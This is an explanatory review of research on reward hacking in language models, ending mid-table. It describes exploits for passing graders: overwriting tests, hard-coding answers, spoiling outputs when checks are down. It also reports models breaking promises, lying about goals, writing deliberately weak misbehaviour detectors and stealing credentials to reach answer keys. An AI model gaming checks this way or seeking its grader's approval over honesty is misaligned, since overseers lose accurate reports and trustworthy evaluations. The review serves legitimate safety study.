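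Studies disagree about how far training can move a model beyond its starting habits. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning of models trained with RLVR already lay within the range of what their base models could produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites other studies in which longer, carefully controlled training went further. Gaming depends on what the policy produces now, which may differ from what it produced at the start. A policy that has learned to study its tests closely may find tricks that the starting model would almost never have tried.

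### Models that were slow to game

*Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to make open models game their rewards, which proved harder than expected. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and a verifier vulnerable to each kind. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the policy could alter the test inputs before the verifier used them to compute the expected outputs. Each problem included a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the policy could in principle work out the exploit.

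The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using many variations of reinforcement learning. It measured gaming as the gap between the reward from the vulnerable verifier and the reward from a secure one. In the run it describes, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap overstates the gaming, because some of it came from honest attempts that had bugs but passed the vulnerable verifier's limited tests. The models learned gaming faster only when the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

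EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25 per cent of the time, while Qwen's rate fell below 5 per cent. The models therefore had about the same ability to exploit loopholes but very different tendencies to do so unprompted.

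EleutherAI suspects that this is why its Qwen models learned so slowly, though it had not yet run the matching reinforcement-learning experiment on GPT-OSS. In the LeetCode experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 steps, so Qwen models are not resistant in general. One trick worked on every problem there, whereas EleutherAI's models faced 26 kinds of exploit, and learning one kind may not help much with the others.

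A later result fits this explanation. The model card *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* describes a version of Qwen3-8B that EleutherAI had trained on documents about exploits. When asked to game, it succeeded in 2.1 per cent of attempts, against 0.9 per cent for the original, and mostly used the same three kinds of exploit. During reinforcement learning on problems where those three kinds were plentiful, the model came to game almost all the time within tens of steps, but gaming did not become common on problem sets where they were sparse.

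EleutherAI also fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and tested checkpoints on kinds of exploit that were not in the training data. The exploit rate rose from about 0.03 per cent at the first checkpoint to 61 per cent at the last one tested. The group searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Early on, 35 of 56 successful exploits involved reasoning with no such word, but later only 32 of 192 did. The first exploits thus seem to be mostly accidents that fool the verifier. This was supervised fine-tuning, so accidental exploits might not come first in reinforcement learning, but an accident earns the same reward there as a deliberate exploit.

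### Fine-tuning data with a few cheats in it

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code*, which uses a number puzzle with an editable test, showed that a few cheating solutions in this data can determine whether the model exploits the loophole during reinforcement learning.

The team first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the reward. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they had the same loophole.

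The team then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution, and these cheats passed the filter. They made up about 1.2 per cent of the remaining 15,599 examples, or roughly 190.

After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never gamed. Reinforcement learning then increased the gaming, in some cases within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not gamed before, gamed 96 per cent of puzzles after this training. When the same reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on data without the cheats, the model gamed almost no puzzles and solved about 78 per cent honestly. The cheats in the fine-tuning data therefore caused the gaming in that model.

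A further test varied the proportion of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Three small models began gaming earlier when 10 or 20 per cent of the examples were cheats than when 5 per cent were. Training on these examples also seems to have taught a particular trick. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checking function, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its own way to game, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

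The effect of contamination varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly gamed after the same fine-tuning, and the gaming rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. The team suggests that earlier training may explain the difference, but did not test this.

### Hidden keywords and competing rewards

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, argues that gaming depends on training dynamics as well as on how the reward is specified. It says people too often treat gaming purely as a specification problem, to be solved by writing better rewards. The same faulty reward can lead to gaming or not, depending on how common the trick is and whether the policy can still earn more by doing the task.

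To test this, the company gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct short writing tasks with a secret bonus for using a particular word, such as "silver". The visible reward depended on rules in the prompt, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The total reward was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

where w is the weight of the bonus. The prompt never mentioned the bonus, so the policy could learn about it only by happening to use the word.

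In the first set of experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent when training stopped at step 100. The data do not support Prime Intellect's conclusion that rarity never makes a trick safe, because the rarest word still appeared about once in 640 stories. The three lowest percentages are exactly what one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples would give, so they may be very rough estimates. A trick that occurs once in ten million rollouts might never appear in a run of ordinary length.

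The second set of experiments kept "silver" as the hidden word and changed how the visible task was scored:

| Visible reward | What the policy could gain from the task | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Only for following every rule | Almost nothing, since it never managed this | 38 |
| For the easiest rule alone | Nothing, since it already followed it | 47 |
| For following any one rule | Nothing, since it already did | 51 |
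| Average over all the rules | Steady improvement | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Steady improvement | 77 |

The policy picked up the keyword fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when it could steadily improve at the task. The company attributes this to how little information each rollout carries about what earned its reward. As long as responses differ a lot in how well they follow the rules, those differences dominate the updates. When every response gets the same visible score, only the keyword separates a good rollout from a bad one.

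The company tried to block the keyword "silver" with a rule against words containing the letter "v", but the policy learned the keyword more readily. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, which limited how far the policy could raise its visible score. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours had a similar effect, bringing the takeover forward from step 64 to step 41. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely to appear in the first place.

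Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each condition, so small differences, such as 47 against 51 steps, may be due to chance. The company also planted a faulty reward in every run that learned the keyword, and without that bonus there would have been nothing to game. The experiments support the claim that training dynamics affect whether and when a policy exploits a faulty reward, but the reward specification is still just as much a cause.

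### Which trick wins, and on which problems

Lyu and colleagues, who trained policies against judges that accept empty answers, combined frequency and acceptance in a single measure, exposure. It is the number of times per step that a trick can be expected to earn a reward:

exposure = rollouts per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

In a step of 256 rollouts, a trick that the policy uses 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about 6 times on average. If the policy uses it only 0.3 per cent of the time, the average falls below 0.5.

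The team varied the first share by mixing 14 kinds of empty answer into the fine-tuning data at three different rates. In all 12 main runs that ended in exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the trick the policy used most often came first in two. Exposure also correctly predicted the first trick in six further runs, which were set up so that one of the two simpler measures would predict the wrong trick.

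Exposure predicts only which trick a run exploits first. In several runs, another trick later replaced it, one that the judge accepted more often. Once most rollouts in a group use the first trick, a rollout needs a better than average chance of acceptance to gain from being compared with the others.

Exploitation also depended on how hard the problems were. The team compared hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. An accepted trick had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones, where more of the other responses in its group also passed. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may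 not be the only reason.

In the keyword experiments, by contrast, very easy tasks encouraged gaming, probably because the keyword added a bonus on top of the visible reward. Using it still increased the total reward after the policy had mastered the task. An empty answer gets no more reward than a correct one, so a policy that can already solve the problem has little to gain from leaving the answer empty.

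Task difficulty also affects gaming in models that have finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models access to hidden solutions and exploitable bugs in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. The rate of gaming rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and puzzle.

### Capability thresholds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They trained agents that did not use language models in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. In most of the experiments they varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell as the networks grew, it dropped abruptly at a certain size.

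In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

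A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that gamed the proxy, so a good correlation was weak evidence that an agent was not gaming it.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points. Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one setting. Increasing any of these tended to lower the true reward, though when they trained longer on the Atari game, it rose first.

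Results from language models are less consistent. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that gamed most after contaminated fine-tuning had 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B hardly gamed. In Prime Intellect's prompt experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model learned the keyword later than a 1-billion-parameter model with every prompt. The difference was only two steps when the prompt had no added instruction, but when the prompt allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller model learned the keyword by step 51, while the larger one had not learned it after 100 steps. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of 2 and 8 billion parameters and found that the effect of size depended on the training algorithm. The small model was far more prone to gaming when trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, than with GRPO itself,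 but the large model was about equally resistant with either.

The effects of capability and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate when comparing finished models, because the more capable ones have often had more reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tried to separate them by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with its sibling R1-Zero on the same tasks, and found much more gaming in R1-Zero. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to gaming beyond any general effect of capability, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

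How hard the loophole is to find may matter more than model size. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. When the answer was in plain view, the policy earned almost full reward within a few training steps. When finding it took one, two or three steps of inference, the policy took progressively longer to reach about the same reward. A more capable model would presumably find the longer routes sooner, but it would also solve more problems honestly, so greater capability could make exploitation either more or less likely.

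### Settings, chance and length of training

Runs with the same model and loophole can differ a great deal. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most with a loophole that let the policy overwrite its tests. It defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half the rollouts gamed. Some starting policies gamed more than others before training but reached onset later, so the initial rate alone did not determine the timing.

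Several ordinary training settings changed when gaming began. Generating more rollouts per prompt tended to make it start earlier, as the sampling example suggests. Putting easy problems first also led to early gaming, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where the model produced few legitimate solutions that could earn reward instead of the exploit. Gaming began 96.6 per cent later, on average, with four orderings chosen with the help of a simulator than with four standard orderings of the same problems.

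Chance also affected when exploitation began. For each of eight sets of training settings, the team ran ten repeats and used five to predict the median onset of the other five, with an average error of 23.5 per cent. The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, was off by only 11.3 per cent. Many comparisons in this field use one run per condition, so researchers could easily mistake chance differences for effects of the conditions.

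An initially rare exploit can overtake a more common one. In a second environment, the policy could pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the problem. At first, it did this fairly often through flawed but genuine attempts and rarely by hard-coding the examples, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues found that reinforcing hard-coding on some problems made gaming more likely on others. Unlike a flawed algorithm for one problem, hard-coding can work wherever the examples are visible.

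A loophole may go unexploited because training ends before the trick has been rewarded often enough to take over. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its takeover began. At six rewards per step, 804 rewards take 134 steps, but at half a reward per step, even 234 take 468 steps, longer than their 300-step runs. A run that ends without gaming is therefore weak evidence that the loophole is harmless.

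Initial frequency and prior exposure to cheats have the best experimental support of these factors, because researchers changed the fine-tuning data while keeping the model and the loophole the same. The evidence on task difficulty is also good, although the hard and easy problems sometimes differed in other ways. The effect of capability is the least settled for language models, because models of different sizes or families also differ in what they learned before reinforcement learning.

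## What gaming in training leaves in the finished model

A policy keeps the habits it learned from loopholes in training even when those loopholes are gone. o3 gamed METR's tests although doing so earned it no reward, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even without the instructions that had first encouraged it to. But two models that cheated equally often in training may have learned different things, and may behave very differently on new tasks.

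### A trick, a readiness to game and reward-seeking

Suppose three coding models all cheated on the leap-year tests during training. The first learned one narrow trick, marking difficult tests to be skipped, and has no other way to cheat if the software ignores those marks. The second learned a general tendency to look for ways around hard tests, so on an unfamiliar task it may find a trick it never used in training. The third learned reward-seeking, which means basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It hard-codes the answers if it believes the grader checks only three years, but writes the correct rule if it believes the grader checks every year since 1600.

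*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a clear case of reward-seeking. The researchers asked a version of o3 from late in its training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

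None of the three implies the others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model can skip tests out of habit without reasoning about reward, and that a reward-seeker can behave well without gaming anything. A general readiness to game doesn't require reward-seeking either. A model might cheat because it is trying to finish the task, or because it writes code as a careless programmer would, even if it believed the grader would disapprove.

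The three can also have different causes. A narrow trick needs a loophole that rewards it, but reward-seeking can develop even under a flawless grader. A policy that correctly predicts what that grader rewards earns full reward, and training cannot penalise its motive because its responses are exactly what the developers wanted. Closing every loophole would therefore stop the reward for tricks but would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking.

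### Eight settings before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether training a model to reason makes it game tasks unlike those it trained on. They built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended:

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
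| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the service from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, although one expects a wrong output |
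| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

The team then compared four pairs of open models. In three pairs, the developer had used reinforcement learning for reasoning to turn the first model into the second. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, Mistral made Magistral 1.2 from Mistral Medium 3, and Alibaba made QwQ-32B from Qwen 2.5 32B. The fourth pair was two versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, the earlier of which had already learned to imitate written reasoning.

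Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. These increases are relative, so a model that gamed 10 per cent of the time would do so 27 per cent of the time after a 170 per cent increase. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, perhaps because its first model had imitated reasoning from R1 and QwQ-32B, the later models in two of the other pairs. The next smallest was 56 per cent, for the DeepSeek pair.

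On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the three settings the paper classes as coding, which include data entry, and by 43 per cent in the other five. All the later models had trained with verifiable rewards on data that included mathematics and code. They may have gamed similar tasks in training, or training without any gaming may have changed how they approach code. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include the training records.

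The two models in each pair also differ in more than verifiable rewards. Some of the later models were trained partly with reward models, and OLMo's developers also used direct preference optimisation. The earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to be able to game them. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to cheat. The results are good evidence that reasoning training as a whole increases gaming in new settings, but not that RLVR alone does.

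Some of the settings also allow innocent explanations. A tactful employee might not ask a furious customer for a rating, whatever the effect on their average. The multiple-choice prompts state which answer will score highly, and a model might take this as an instruction to choose that answer.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long the models reasoned. All six models they compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If gaming were a reflex and the models' reasoning were mostly well-intentioned, more reasoning should have reduced gaming. However, the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with it. Reasoning therefore seems to contribute to some of the gaming, but some gaming happens without it.

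### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A more direct test is to change what the model believes about the grader. If the model has only a fixed habit, its behaviour should stay the same.

In one such experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how its charts looked. The automatic check for speed and appearance was out of service. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts' colours, noted that nothing would catch this, and marked its work as ready. The researchers then reran the model many times from just before that decision. Adding a message that the check was working again eliminated the cheating, while a message that it was still out of service had little effect.

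The cheat in that rollout was therefore not just a fixed habit. But the model cheated this way in only 2 of 77 rollouts, and the message may have changed more than its beliefs about the check. Someone who repairs a check on the charts' appearance presumably cares how the charts look, so a model that wanted only to please its users might also have stopped cheating.

Højmark and colleagues designed their method to separate these motives. They also avoided putting the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. GPT-5.5 recognised a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. In another case, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this, so even behaviour that favours users can be reward-seeking.

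The team instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and academic papers, written as though a false claim were true. They generated about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each claim. The documents described what a grader or another party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, because the model being trained might have imitated that behaviour.

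Researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns a grader's preferences may treat them as users' preferences too.

The team therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. Python programmers can build a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

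grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (share when users want them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of zero, and one that favoured users would have a negative gap.

For most comparisons, the team replaced each share p with its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because percentage points understate changes near 0 or 100 per cent. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and one from 50 to 54 per cent are both 4 points, but the first changes the log odds by 1.65 and the second by only 0.16.

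To check that the method can identify which party a model favours, the team applied it to three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one trained to favour the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the intended party. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour the user slightly favoured the grader. The team suggests that the training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

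### Four checkpoints of o3

OpenAI had saved checkpoints of o3 during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training, and the team tested four of them. Each could side with the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, which makes six opposing pairs. The test used two opposite copies for each combination of a pair and one of three coding-style features, so it required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

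Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour over users, leadership and the law all grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but mixed on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

Coding style has no moral importance, so the team repeated the test with honesty. In the broken-promises test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting honesty and the other wanting the task done at any cost. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

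| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not cause it to lie. Documents that attributed the demand for honesty to the grader made it honest, while those that attributed the demand to its developers hardly changed its behaviour. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

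In one rollout, which the team picked for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken promises as failures. It then reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it kept its promise, so it made the promise and broke it. Counting such remarks about the grader would have missed most of the change between checkpoints, because in separate tests the early and late checkpoints both discussed the grader in about 30 per cent of transcripts.

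Højmark and colleagues concluded that the trend was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by any of the other alternatives they examined, including longer reasoning. The small gaps between the other parties don't alone rule out better absorption. A model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it learned, while a constant preference for the grader would become more visible as its learning improved.

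Højmark and colleagues also cite related evidence from Anthropic's models. A monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether an environment was open to exploitation. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This last result suggests that the model used information about the grader to some extent, although awareness of a grader does not by itself mean that a model acts to satisfy it.

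### Does gaming increase reward-seeking?

In separate work, Redwood Research had trained versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to edit the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these with the original models by looking at whether they chose comprehensions or loops on short Python tasks. GPT-OSS's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points, and Kimi's from 2 to 15. The larger rise for GPT-OSS matches Redwood's impression that it had learned to game more readily.

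The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, which has nothing to do with choosing a comprehension over a loop. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to follow the grader's preference about loops more closely, so the GPT-OSS version had probably learned something broader. It is less clear how much the loopholes contributed. If ordinary reinforcement learning also increases reward-seeking, as the o3 results suggest, part of the rise might have occurred on the same tasks with their tests protected. Training a third copy on the protected tasks would show how much.

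The method has other limits. The o3 trend comes from one run at one company, and the tasks were mostly short. Fine-tuning may change more than the intended beliefs. Models also recalled the documents less reliably in complex tasks than when asked about them directly. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked. If the team found no reward-seeking in a new model, the documents might simply have failed to change the model's beliefs. Future models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide their reaction to it.

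Whether reward-seeking leads to bad behaviour depends on what the model believes about its graders. The late checkpoint was honest 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have seen a largely honest model and learned little about how it behaves when it expects a different grader or no grader.

### From cheating on code to sabotage

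In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and destructive elsewhere. The company first taught the model about the cheats, largely through synthetic documents like those Højmark and colleagues later used. It then trained the model in its own production coding environments.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but also did harmful things nobody had trained it to do. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, but answered that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote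 a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

RLHF made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved.

Anthropic then trained models with different instructions about cheating in their prompts. Models whose prompts allowed or encouraged cheating still cheated, but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. That misbehaviour was most common in models whose prompts strictly warned against cheating. The context in which a model cheated therefore strongly affected what else it learned.

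The usual explanation is that training strengthens whatever kind of character would have produced the rewarded response. Suppose the model acts as a malicious character 1 per cent of the time and as an obedient one otherwise. The malicious character cheats in 90 per cent of its rollouts regardless of the prompt. The obedient one cheats in 90 per cent if the prompt permits it and in 2 per cent if the prompt forbids it. (These numbers are invented.)

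| Prompt | Share of malicious rollouts that cheat | Share of obedient rollouts that cheat | Share of all cheating that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating forbidden | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| Cheating permitted | 90% | 90% | 1% |

When the prompt forbids cheating but only cheating earns reward, the malicious character earns far more than the obedient one, so training makes the malicious character more common. When the prompt permits cheating, both earn the same and training favours neither. This explanation matches Anthropic's results, but it is a theory about what happened inside the model, which comparing prompts doesn't test directly.

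The synthetic documents may also have contributed to the outcome. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that documents which only discuss Claude's tendency to game rewards can either increase or reduce that tendency. Documents that teach a model about cheats might similarly affect how it regards cheating and what sort of character it associates with cheating.

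Consistent with this, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b showed almost no wider misalignment after learning, without such documents, to game a varied set of coding environments. Adding a prompt partway through training that called gaming unsafe and unacceptable did not change this. Both models can become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, but they also differ from Anthropic's model in their earlier training and in the environments they learned from. A reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute, which did supply knowledge of the cheats, found wider misalignment in only some open models and runs. The documents may therefore contribute to wider misalignment, but they don't guarantee it.

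Anthropic later trained a model the size of its Opus series on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that lacked either a clear grader or a way to earn high reward by misbehaving. This looks more like reward-seeking than the general malice of the earlier experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

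### Rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recently examined how often finished models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In one task that was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

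The security company Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The AISI rates below are each based on 475 runs and come from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

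| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
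| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The AISI and Gray Swan tests count different things, so their results don't show that OpenAI's models became 10 times more honest between July and December. AISI counts attempts to break the rules of a hacking task, whether or not they succeed. Gray Swan also counts actions that defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. That is harmful, but it might come from carelessness rather than an attempt to fool a scorer.

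The tests also offer different opportunities to cheat. Impossible tasks can be passed only by cheating, and internet access lets a model search for the solution. Measured rates depend on detection too: AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating, and regards its rates as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases. With 475 runs per model, the small difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. METR, by contrast, recorded its highest detected rate for any public model with GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of its own set-ups.

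A model's rate of cheating can change greatly even when its weights stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

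The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Vaid's agents received no training between problems. Any single cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular situation, which includes what the model has just seen others do.

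A model's cheating rate also doesn't show what the model learned. Suppose two models each cheat in 10 per cent of runs. The first has learned a narrow trick that happens to work on a tenth of the tasks. The second is a reward-seeker that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it, which it does on a tenth of the tasks. Blocking the trick would fix only the first model. The second might have a cheating rate of zero if it recognised the test.

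AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and inferred that the techniques used to train each model, including alignment training, have a large effect. This is plausible, but the finding doesn't show which techniques are responsible. A model might rarely cheat because its training environments had few loopholes, because cheating was penalised, or because later training suppressed a habit it had already learned. Comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra can't distinguish between these explanations, because the companies trained the models differently and have not fully disclosed how.

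Even access to the training records may not be enough to find the cause of a model's behaviour. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it could not find a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased in successive production models, and has some evidence that changes to its reinforcement-learning and alignment environments caused the decrease.

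## How to tell the causes apart

As Anthropic's investigation shows, it is hard to work backwards from a finished model to the cause of its behaviour. A better method is to train again from the same starting model, changing one of the three parts of training that can be at fault and keeping the other two fixed. These parts are the environment, the grader, and the goal as the developers have stated it, for example in the instructions they give a judge. If the gaming disappears, the part that changed was one of its causes.

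Two policies can earn the same score by gaming a test in different ways, each of which needs a different fix. Suppose both pass the three leap-year tests without using the calendar rule, one by hard-coding the answers and the other by editing the test file. Making the file read-only stops the editing but not the hard-coding. Testing 200 more years defeats a program that covers only the original three, but a policy that edits the file can make the longer test return true just as easily.

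Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start by checking saved responses. These checks can show that bad responses earned reward, but researchers need a new run to show that the behaviour would not have developed without that reward.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test that would confirm it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole in the environment | The policy changes tests, files or scores | Close the loophole and retrain | The repair may also change how hard the task is |
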